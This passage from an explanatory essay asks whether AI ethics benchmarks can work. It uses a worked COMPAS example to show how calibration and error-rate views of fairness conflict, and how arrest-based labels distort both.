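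The argument shows that a high score doesn't prove a system is ethical. It is less convincing as a proof that ethics benchmarks are impossible. Many moral questions are not dilemmas, and people who disagree about whether moral facts exist can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone poison a neighbour. A test made of such cases could identify some bad systems. Rare situations are a problem for tests of medical diagnosis too, but a test that misses them can still be useful.

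LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, and claim only that a model matches a particular set of values in a particular context. This turns part of the problem into a factual question. For example, researchers can ask tenants in one city whether they accept a chatbot's advice. It doesn't remove disagreement, because those tenants may mean different things by "fair".

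Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict. Their main example is a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two groups of 100 defendants each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
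| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but won't reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups 80% of those flagged will reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk in either group. The company that made COMPAS defended it on similar grounds. But among people who won't reoffend, the program flags 20% of the first group (10 of 50) and 5% of the second (4 of 80). Journalists who investigated COMPAS called it unfair because it had this kind of disparity in its errors. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both standards, so people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the program is fair.

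Testing is still useful in such a dispute because some faults matter whichever understanding is right. COMPAS counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If the police arrest people in the first group more readily for the same conduct, the figure of 50 is too high, and neither side can use the table to show that the program meets that side's standard.
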